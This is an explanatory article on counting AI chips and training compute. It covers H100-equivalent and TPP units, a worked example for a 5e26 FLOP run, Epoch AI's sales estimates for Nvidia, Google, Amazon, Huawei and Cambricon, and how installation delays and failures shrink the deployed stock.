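# Counting AI chips and training compute: supply, stockpiles, use and policy

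## What is counted: chips, capacity and computation

Computing power, usually shortened to compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, alongside data, algorithms and skilled people. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors built to train and run AI models in data centres. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months.

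Governments want to know how many of these chips exist and who holds them, partly because the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. Researchers use the same figures to forecast AI progress, and industry analysts use them to judge the market. No public register lists the chips, so everyone works with estimates. A widely used one comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on chips, data centres and models. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all the chips sold by the time the explorer launched were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s.

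The word "compute" can mean either capacity or computation. Capacity is the number of operations that a chip, or a building full of chips, could perform each second. Computation is the total number of operations that the chips performed over a period such as a day, a year or a training run. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications, and capacity is measured in FLOP per second. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because Nvidia writes "FLOPS" for capacity, while many writers on AI policy use "FLOPs" for computation.

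### Why supply is finite

A published algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, and any number of people can use it at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing hardware differs on both points. A chip has a "finite throughput", so while one user's job occupies it, nobody else can use that computing power. Whoever holds the chip can also shut others out, for example by disconnecting it from the network.

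That alone would not make compute scarce if chipmakers could expand output quickly, but they can't. Sastry and colleagues describe a supply chain with high entry barriers and very few firms at its key steps. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that took decades to develop and that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Over a year or two, existing factories therefore limit new supply, and chips that go to one buyer are unavailable to others. Over a longer period, firms can build new factories and raise that limit, so "finite" always means finite over some period.

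A single firm's compute can grow faster than the world's total compute if the firm takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues, however, that if the leading AI developers come to hold a much larger share, the pace of total production will limit their growth more directly.

### The account of chips

Chips last for several years, so the number in existence depends on what happened in earlier periods as well as this one. The basic account is:

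**Stock at end of period = stock at start + additions − failures − retirements**

The stock is the quantity at one moment. The other terms are flows, quantities per quarter or per year. For the whole world this is complete. For one country or one firm, chips also cross the boundary:

**Stock at end = stock at start + additions − failures − retirements + transfers in − transfers out**

Resold, relocated and smuggled chips all count as transfers. Each transfer must be subtracted from one account and added to another, so the world total stays the same. Renting a chip is not a transfer, because the chip stays where it is and the customer only buys time on it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership follows this convention and counts chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's.

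Suppose a firm starts the year with 100,000 H100s. It buys 60,000 new ones, retires 6,000 and sells 10,000 to another firm, and 4,000 fail. It ends the year with 140,000.

Any count of chips also needs a rule for when to include a chip. Epoch AI mostly relies on the revenue that chip makers report, which they book when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, and the chip may not be in use in a data centre until weeks or months later. The number of chips sold is therefore somewhat higher than the number deployed.

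### Durable chips, perishable time

The same chips can be used for another training run when one ends. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data centre of late 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times every month.

A government or a company can stockpile chips but not computation, except in the form of results such as a trained model. If a chip stands idle for an hour, its owner cannot make up the lost computation by running it at double speed later.

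Chips that arrive in December count in full towards the year-end stock but contribute almost nothing to that year's computation. If the invented firm's purchases and losses are spread evenly over the year, it has 120,000 chips on average, or 120,000 chip-years of working time (43.8 million chip-days).

Turning chip time into computation takes two more quantities:

**Computation (FLOP) = chips × peak speed (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)**

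A chip's peak speed is the maximum in its maker's specifications. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a workload uses. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, large training runs typically reach 30–50%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

People also use "utilisation" for the share of hours in which a chip is running. A chip that runs for 80% of the hours in a year, at 40% of its peak, performs 32% of its theoretical maximum computation, because the two shares multiply. For a single training run, the time in the formula is the running time, so only the share of peak matters.

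### Units for adding up different chips

A plain count of chips would treat an old processor and a new one as equal. Epoch AI instead converts each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e):

**H100e = the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's**

"8-bit" means that each number is eight binary digits long. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and on the H100 halving the length doubles the speed. "Dense" speeds exclude the gain from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros that lie in a regular pattern. Nvidia's product page gives the main version of the H100 a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1,979 trillion 16-bit ones, and both figures assume sparsity. Nvidia's technical introduction to the chip (2022) lists both dense and sparse speeds, and the sparse ones are twice as high. The dense speeds are therefore 1,979 trillion at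 8 bits and 989.5 trillion at 16 bits. Because 1,979 trillion is both the dense 8-bit speed and the sparse 16-bit speed, misreading it can cause an error of a factor of two.

One H100 is 1 H100e by definition. Nvidia's previous data-centre chip, the A100, performs 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which makes it equal to 0.32 H100e. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million.

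US export rules use a related unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100 both lengths give the same answer:

- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- at 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Writers usually round this to 15,800. The unit dates from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls. BIS's earlier formula was bits × TOPS, where TOPS means trillions of operations per second. Qualcomm (2024), a maker of phone and PC chips, explains TOPS as a count of additions, multiplications and similar operations. But AI chips mostly perform multiply-accumulates, which multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, and each of these could be counted as one operation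 or two. One commenter told BIS that the industry had no consistent definition, and BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. Under TPP, each one counts as two operations, and Epoch AI counts them the same way.

TPP can be summed across chips, so a regulator can use it to set a quota. The February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

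The two units agree for most chips. The A100's TPP of 4,992, for example, is also 0.32 of the H100's. They differ for chips that lack an 8-bit mode, for which Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead. A chip that matched the H100's 16-bit speed but had no 8-bit mode would have the same TPP as the H100 but count as only half an H100e.

### What one number leaves out

Both units measure how fast a chip can calculate when nothing slows it down. Sastry and colleagues list three other specifications that affect a chip's quality: memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor) and the bandwidth of the links between chips. Two versions of the H100 on Nvidia's product page show that one chip can be better than another on some specifications and worse on others.

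| | H100 SXM | H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit peak, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 1,670.5 |
| H100e | 1 | 0.84 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 13,364 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 94 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.9 TB/s |
| Chip-to-chip links (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s |

The NVL has 16% less capacity by either unit, but it has more memory and faster access to it. In the time an SXM takes to fetch one byte from memory, it could perform about 590 8-bit operations (1,979 trillion divided by 3.35 trillion). Work that needs fewer operations per byte leaves the processor idle part of the time. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, often needs fewer because the chip has to reread the model's parameters for each fragment of text it produces. The NVL may well be faster at such work. Its slower links are a handicap in large training runs, where thousands of chips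 constantly exchange results.

Measured in H100e, the H100 is 3.2 times as powerful as the A100, but Nvidia's own comparisons of the two chips vary widely. When the H100 launched, Nvidia claimed up to 9 times faster training and up to 30 times faster inference on large language models, while its current product page lists up to 4 times faster training for a model of GPT-3's size. These are a vendor's best cases, and some compare whole clusters with different networks, but no single ratio could represent them all. Software also matters, because a chip with immature programming tools will reach a smaller share of its peak performance, which appears in the formula as low utilisation.

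According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), US regulators dropped an earlier single-number measure of computer performance because it rated machines made from cheap, widely available processors on a par with specialised supercomputers. Even so, peak speed is still the common unit for AI chips because makers publish it and it is easy to add up.

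### A worked example: 5e26 FLOP

In September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates was xAI's Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP (5 followed by 26 zeros), according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). A year later, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. Developers often don't disclose these figures, so there may be larger runs.

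How many H100s would a run of this size need if it lasted 100 days, used 16-bit arithmetic and reached 40% utilisation?

1. Peak 16-bit speed of one H100: 989.5 trillion, or 9.895e14, FLOP per second.
2. Speed at 40% utilisation: 9.895e14 × 0.4 = 3.958e14 FLOP per second.
3. Length of the run: 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 million seconds.
4. Computation per chip: 3.958e14 × 8.64 million = 3.42e21 FLOP.
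5. Chips: 5e26 ÷ 3.42e21 = about 146,000.

In chip time, the run takes 14.6 million chip-days, or 351 million chip-hours. The number of chips moves in inverse proportion to both assumptions:

| H100s needed | 60 days | 100 days | 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% utilisation | 325,000 | 195,000 | 130,000 |
| 40% utilisation | 244,000 | 146,000 | 97,000 |
| 50% utilisation | 195,000 | 117,000 | 78,000 |

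Ordinary values can therefore give an answer between 78,000 and 325,000 chips. The choice of number format matters as much. With 8-bit numbers throughout, the peak speed would double, and the run would need 73,000 chips at the same 40% of peak. H100e is based on 8-bit speed, but this example uses 16-bit speed, so converting a stock in H100e into 16-bit training runs requires a figure of 989.5 trillion operations per second for each H100e.

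The figure of 146,000 chips is calculated from round assumptions and does not describe xAI's actual cluster. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* puts the run at 246 million H100-hours, well below the 351 million used in that calculation. Over 100 days, that would be about 102,500 chips. Together, 246 million H100-hours and 5e26 FLOP imply a utilisation of 57% of the 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range, or 29% of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI warns that both the FLOP and chip-hour estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the mismatch may just reflect an error in one of the estimates.

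At the example's rate, one idle day across the 146,000 chips would lose 5e24 FLOP, or 1% of the run. The invented firm from earlier, with its 43.8 million chip-days, could complete three such runs in its year if no chips were ever idle or used for experiments or serving customers.

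## Estimating how many AI chips have been sold

Chip makers report their revenue every quarter but rarely publish how many AI chips they sold, so researchers infer the numbers from revenue, prices, production costs and occasional remarks by executives. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public dataset of such estimates, broken down by chip model and quarter. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States, and Huawei and Cambricon in China. The companies disclose different information, so Epoch AI uses several methods.

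### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the computing power in the dataset, so its count matters most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation. For each chip in each quarter, it comes down to:

**Chips sold = hardware revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ its average price**

Revenue is the most reliable input. Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into compute and networking, and Epoch AI uses only the compute part, which leaves out most of the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue was about $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion in the next, $102.3 billion in the one after that, and $111.0 billion in the three quarters to October 2025. A little of this comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of it as hardware revenue.

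Nvidia does not regularly break that revenue down by chip, so Epoch AI estimates each chip's share from what Nvidia executives say when they present results. Most of the revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from the Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory. The next generation, Blackwell, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. Nvidia also sold weaker chips designed to comply with US export rules on China. One of them, the H20, accounted for about 13% of revenue between February 2024 and April 2025.

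Nvidia publishes no list prices for its recent AI chips. Epoch AI collects press reports, analysts' estimates and executives' remarks, and sets a range for each chip:

| Chip | Price range |
|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
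| B200 (Blackwell) | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | $38,000–49,000 |

The ranges also have to allow for the chips Nvidia sells inside complete servers, because the other server parts add to its compute revenue. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone. But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers, so the effect on Nvidia's average revenue per chip is probably much smaller than 38%.

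In the quarter with $11 billion of Blackwell revenue, Nvidia would have sold about 333,000 Blackwell chips at $33,000 each, or about 262,000 at $42,000 each. Epoch AI makes a Monte Carlo estimate, in which a program draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as the price, from its range, calculates the number of chips and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the uncertainty range. For the B200 in the first quarter of 2025, the median was 521,000 chips and the range was 444,000 to 609,000.

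Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts them to calendar quarters by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. This slightly misdates sales but does not change the total. A wrong price is more serious because it can bias the count in the same direction every quarter, so adding more quarters would not average out the error.

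### The Hopper case

The evidence on Hopper sales is unusually direct. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion. That is an average of $25,000 per chip, although both figures look rounded.

Epoch AI estimates a higher revenue from the accounts, about $126 billion, by multiplying each quarter's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share. That would mean about 5 million chips at $25,000 per chip, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Epoch AI considers the lower count more likely because Huang is unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million.

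But $30,000 is more than many price reports support. In September 2024, for example, the research firm SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000–23,000. Some of the $126 billion may therefore have come from something other than Hopper chips. Epoch AI lists several candidates:

- server parts that Nvidia sold along with the chips
- the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip that the model leaves out
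- software and other small items
- sales of A100s or Blackwell chips that the model wrongly assigns to Hopper.

None of these looks large enough to explain the whole difference. For example, one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2–3 billion for 2023. As a compromise, Epoch AI raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025, partly to allow for server revenue and partly to fit Huang's count. With those prices, the model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips.

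### Checking the model against Nvidia's disclosure

For Blackwell, Huang's slide showed 6 million GPUs, again excluding China. He was counting dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies, so the figure corresponds to 3 million chips.

| Sales to October 2025 | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
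| Blackwell chips | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The last row counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100e, the ratio in Epoch AI's data.

The Hopper result is weak evidence for the model, because Epoch AI had already adjusted its Hopper prices with Huang's number in mind. Blackwell is a better test, and the model did worse on it. The model's estimate of 2.54 million chips equals about 5.1 million dies, too few to round to the disclosed 6 million. The disclosed number also lies outside the model's stated uncertainty. Even if sales had reached the top of Epoch AI's 90% range in every quarter, the total would have been 2.97 million chips, below the 3 million that 6 million dies implies.

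Epoch AI suggests that the model may count some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue, which could explain about half of the gap. At roughly $29,000 each, the 300,000 extra Hoppers are worth about $9 billion, enough to pay for some 220,000 of the 460,000 missing Blackwells. The other half would disappear if the average Blackwell had sold for about $36,000 instead of the $39,000 that the model implies. Price reports are too scattered to rule that out, and Nvidia sells some cheaper Blackwell versions.

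The combined count is only 2% low because the errors for the two generations partly cancel. They cancel less in H100e because the estimate undercounts Blackwell chips and overcounts Hopper chips, and each Blackwell chip is worth more H100e. Even a 15% error for one generation is modest compared with the uncertainty about other companies' chips.

### Google: a price built up from costs

Google's TPUs had no market price in 2024 and 2025, because Google used them itself or rented them out through its cloud service. Google buys the chips from Broadcom, an American chip company that completes the physical design and orders production from TSMC. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much Google paid Broadcom in total and per chip.

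The total comes mostly from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom processors make up roughly 65–70% of this revenue and networking products the rest, which implies $8–8.5 billion for custom processors. Meta, the other main customer, disclosed spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, so Google spent about $7–7.5 billion. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 cluster around $12 billion.

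To find the price, Epoch AI adds up what each part of a TPU costs to produce: the die, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mounted beside it, the packaging that joins them, and items such as power delivery and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price that is left after production costs:

**Price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)**

At a margin of 60%, Epoch AI's central estimate, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860. The same spending buys 43% more chips at the low price than at the high one.

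Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs $4,600–5,500 to produce and is priced at about $12,000. Two outside estimates of the price, $12,000 and $13,000, are similar, but another research firm estimated $8,000. If that firm is right, the same money bought 50% more chips than Epoch AI's price implies. The chip count also depends on the mix of models, because the TPUv7's price is about three times the TPUv6e's $4,100. Google tends to switch production quickly from one generation to the next, which makes the mix easier to estimate, but Epoch AI still relies heavily on conversations with experts.

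These are the prices Google pays its supplier, and Epoch AI cautions that an outside buyer would probably pay more. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on a TPUv6e in 2025 bought almost six times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100. Dividing the whole industry's chip spending by Nvidia's prices would therefore badly undercount Google's capacity.

AMD sells its AI chips to outside customers, as Nvidia does, so Epoch AI can again divide revenue by price. But AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together. It has said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the first three quarters of 2025, Epoch AI had to estimate their share of data-centre revenue, at 25% to 53% depending on the quarter.

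### Amazon: an estimate that disclosure overturned

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips had shipped by the end of 2025. In a note in the dataset, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that just over 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure, although "landed" could mean delivered or already in operation.

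Epoch AI's earlier estimate rested largely on data centres. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to work out that two large sites serving the AI developer Anthropic held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then scaled this figure up to Amazon's whole stock. In the version it still publishes as a cross-check, Epoch AI assumes that the two sites hold 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic uses 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gives a total of 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

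The site counts gave a sound minimum, and scaling them up to a total probably caused the error. Multiplying the two assumptions gives the sites a share of between 42% and 77% of all Trainium2 chips. If Amazon's figure is right, the true share was about 74%. Satellite images can show how large a site is, but they can't reveal chips in buildings that nobody is monitoring.

The number of older Amazon chips remains very uncertain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to 1 million. Each has about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even at the highest estimate, they would make up only about a fifth of Amazon's total capacity.

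### Huawei: choosing between analysts

Epoch AI has no comparable revenue or unit figures from Huawei, so it compares other analysts' estimates for the company's Ascend chips. Most estimates for 2024 are between 400,000 and 450,000 units of the Ascend 910B, but the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000.

Estimates for 2025 differ much more. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 units of the 910B and 653,000 of the newer and more powerful 910C, while the research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department's figure was just 200,000 Ascend chips in total, but it may cover only chips made entirely in China, without the imported parts Huawei has also relied on. Epoch AI gives most weight to SemiAnalysis because its work is the most detailed, and estimates about 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C.

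In computing power, that comes to 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. The analysts' estimates differ by more than this range covers. Bernstein's numbers would give only about 390,000 H100e at the same conversion rates. Epoch AI warns in the dataset that its ranges for Huawei's unit counts are "relatively unprincipled", since it has no revenue model to base them on.

### Cambricon: subtraction from an annual report

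Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is much smaller than Huawei but discloses more. According to its annual report, it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI is counting only the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's data-centre chip, so it has to subtract the small "edge" chips, which go into other devices.

1. Cambricon's growth figures imply that it sold about 38,943 chips of all kinds in 2024.
2. About 25,042 of these were Siyuan 590s, which leaves 13,901 edge chips.
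3. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 471 yuan each.
4. In 2025 they brought in 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,204 chips.
5. 117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

The second step is the weakest. Epoch AI derives Cambricon's 2024 production, 25,042, from the growth rate in the company's report, and treats all of it as Siyuan 590s sold. Other analysts' estimates of 25,000–26,000 support this. Reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought about 20,000 also support it. That would be about 80% of the total, and Cambricon's largest customer, widely believed to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue.

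A mistake there would have little effect on the 2025 figure. If edge chips had cost half as much, the estimated number of Siyuan 590s would fall to about 103,000, and it cannot exceed 117,436 in any case. Each one equals about 0.26 H100e, so those sold in 2025 total fewer than 30,000 H100e.

### What the dataset leaves out

The dataset omits several companies' chips. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has disclosed little about its Maia chips. Intel aimed to sell 200,000–250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's, but later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory and probably missed that target. Epoch AI also leaves out chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, as well as gaming GPUs and other consumer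 chips.

Epoch AI believes the AI chip makers missing from its count account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on some research into individual companies, on supplies of inputs such as HBM, and on the reasoning that a maker as large as AMD would be hard to overlook. If the missing makers accounted for the full 10%, a tracked total of 20 million H100e would mean about 22 million in all.

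### The total sold

The earlier figure of more than 15 million H100e comes from the dataset's first release, on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI now puts the total at about 20 million by the end of 2025, more than half of it sold during 2025.

The two figures are closer than they look. The quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published later in January add up to about 18 million H100e. They included Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October 2025 and Google's only up to 2 November. They also included the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips (about 0.7 million H100e) that Amazon's disclosure later ruled out. Voronoi, a data graphics site, gives sales for the whole fourth quarter of 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google and about 580,000 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei together. Removing the surplus Trainium2 chips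 and adding sales from the missing weeks brings the total to a little over 20 million.

The total still includes chips that have since failed or gone out of service, because Epoch AI does not subtract them.

### How fast sales are growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, it doubles every seven months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a lower figure on 29 October 2026, with growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months.

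Most of the change comes from the choice of period. For the January figure, Epoch AI fitted one exponential trend to all the quarters since the start of 2022. That included 2023, when, as Epoch AI now points out, quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The October figure starts after that surge. The slower growth was already visible in the January data:

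| Period | Sold in first quarter of period (H100e) | Sold in last quarter of period (H100e) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q1 2024, Nvidia and Google only | 117,000 | 693,000 | 5.9× |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025, all makers covered | 925,000 | 3.89 million | 2.6× |

The choice greatly affects forecasts. Sales that grow 3.3 times a year are 10.9 times as large after two years, compared with 6.25 times for sales that grow 2.5 times a year. Earlier still, Epoch AI had estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019.

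Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence for this is not statistically significant. Sales also tend to pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but booked no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Sales can jump quickly when a stronger chip arrives. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled to 2 million H100e between the second and third quarters of 2026, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000.

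Spending has grown more slowly than computing power because newer chips provide more of it per dollar. Epoch AI's figures for the chips it can price add up to about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025 after adjusting for inflation, an increase of 63%.

The cumulative total can grow at a different rate from quarterly sales. Epoch AI's January data put the total at just under 7 million H100e at the end of 2024, which means it almost tripled in 2025, while annual sales grew about 2.5 times. The total grew faster because small sales in 2022 and 2023 had kept it low at the start of the year. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total's growth will gradually slow to that rate.

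The trend can also be used to update the total roughly. Makers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then grew at 2.5 times a year, makers sold about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the cumulative total to about 42 million. Epoch AI reported on 18 November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If that refers to the cumulative total, which was about 15.5 million in September 2025, the result is similar, at about 40 million.

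## Installation delays, failures and retirement

Chips may take months to enter use after they are counted as sold. Some later break, and owners switch others off because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. The deployed stock, meaning the chips installed and running, is therefore smaller than the sold stock.

### Chips made but not yet sold

A maker's inventory follows the same kind of account as any other stock:

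**Inventory at end = inventory at start + chips made − chips sold − chips scrapped**

Epoch AI leaves this inventory out of its totals. That makes little difference if makers sell their chips quickly, but production and sales can diverge for a year or more. Cambricon publishes figures for both. According to Epoch AI, Cambricon made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025, about 10,200 more than it sold. In 2024 it sold about 13,900 more than it made. If Cambricon counts both figures the same way, the extra chips sold in 2024 must have come from older inventory.

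Estimating Cambricon's sales from its production would have given a figure 36% too low for 2024 and 9% too high for 2025. For the two years combined, the error is about 2%.

Chipmakers sometimes write off inventory, as Intel did with its Gaudi chips. A write-off lowers the chips' value in the company's accounts, but the chips may still exist, and the company can still sell them.

### From sale to operation

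After the sale, a chip often goes first to a server assembler and then to the company that will run it. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to install hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 it said this happened "within weeks". CoreWeave measures from when it receives the hardware, so its figures exclude any time at the assembler.

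Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how such delays would affect the deployed stock at the end of 2025, when makers had sold about 20 million H100e in total. If chips start running one quarter after sale, the deployed stock equals the total sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it is about 12 million, which leaves 40% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 not yet running.

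So short a delay matters this much because most of the chips are new. Suppose that sales have long grown by a factor of g each year. The total sold then also grows by a factor of g each year, so k years ago it was g^(−k) times today's total. The chips in that earlier total are the ones that are now more than k years old:

**Share of the sold stock older than k years = g^(−k)**

At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, 80% of the stock is more than three months old and 63% is more than six months old. For 20 million H100e, that is 15.9 million and 12.6 million, close to Epoch AI's figures. In an industry where sales grew by only 5% a year, a three-month installation delay would leave about 1% of the stock not yet installed.

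By autumn 2026, makers had sold roughly 40 million H100e in total. If the delay between sale and operation was still one quarter, about 8 million of them were not yet running.

A constant installation delay lowers the deployed stock without affecting its growth rate, but a change in the delay does affect growth. If the typical delay fell from three months to one, the share of chips running would rise from 80% to 93%, and working capacity would grow by about a sixth without any extra sales. An electricity shortage would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* warns that chips will sit in warehouses if the grid cannot supply enough power. The delay would then depend on the site and could last much longer than installation takes.

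Nobody has measured the average installation delay across the industry. In an early-2025 estimate of Nvidia's installed capacity, Epoch AI assumed a delay of three months, based on what it called "loose priors", and got a central result of about 4 million H100e. Using delays of one and six months gave a range of about 3 to 5 million.

### How old the stock is

The age formula also shows how much old chips contribute. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates offer a check on it:

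| Age at the end of 2025 | Formula, with g = 2.5 | Epoch AI's sales estimates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 year | 40% | about 35% |
| More than 2 years | 16% | about 8% |
| More than 3 years | 6% | about 1.4% |

The formula overstates the older shares because sales grew much more than 2.5-fold in 2023, which left older chips a smaller part of the total. Epoch AI's estimates understate these shares because the data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers. A separate Epoch AI estimate of Nvidia's installed capacity implies that about 340,000 H100e were already in place at the end of 2021. Adding these raises the share older than three years to about 3%.

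Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, shows how quickly new sales reduce older chips' share of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere chips provided 87% of Nvidia's installed computing power at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later, even though their total capacity rose slightly.

For this reason Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its sales totals. Even if every chip sold before 2023 had been retired, the total at the end of 2025 would be only a few percent too high. Resale causes only a small error for the same reason. An analyst who adds up data centres may count a resold chip at both its old and new sites. Epoch AI calculates that if owners keep chips for three years before selling them and the total grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, resold chips make up less than a twelfth of the total.

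### Physical failures

Two large clusters provide most of the evidence on how often data-centre GPUs fail. Epoch AI draws on both.

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) counted 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or about one every five hours. At that rate, the cluster would have about 1,800 failures a year, or 11 for every 100 GPUs.

The older figures come from the Titan supercomputer, where Ostrouchov and colleagues followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for six years. They found an average of one failure per GPU every 2.9 years, about three times the rate at Meta.

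Both figures are lower bounds on how long chips last because, as Epoch AI points out, the failures were not necessarily catastrophic, and a GPU may have gone back to work afterwards. The two studies also cover different stages of a GPU's life. The Titan study followed GPUs as they aged, while the H100 study covered 54 days of one training run, which provides little evidence of how an H100 behaves in its fifth year.

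To estimate Nvidia's capacity, Epoch AI used a middle value for chip lifespan, assuming a normal distribution with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On that assumption, about 2% of chips fail in their first two years and half fail within five.

The age formula gives a rough estimate of how much capacity failures had removed. If every chip lasted exactly five years and the total grew by a factor of 2.3 each year, the failed share would be the chips more than five years old, which is 2.3^(−5), or 1.6%. Allowing for the spread in lifespans raises this to about 3%, because most of the stock is young and some chips fail early. With a mean lifespan of three years, the failed share would be about 15%.

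The share of capacity lost depends on when chips fail as well as on their average lifespan. If chips failed at Meta's rate throughout their lives and every failure was permanent, the average lifespan would be nine years, but about 12% of the capacity sold would already be gone, because new chips would fail at the same rate as old ones.

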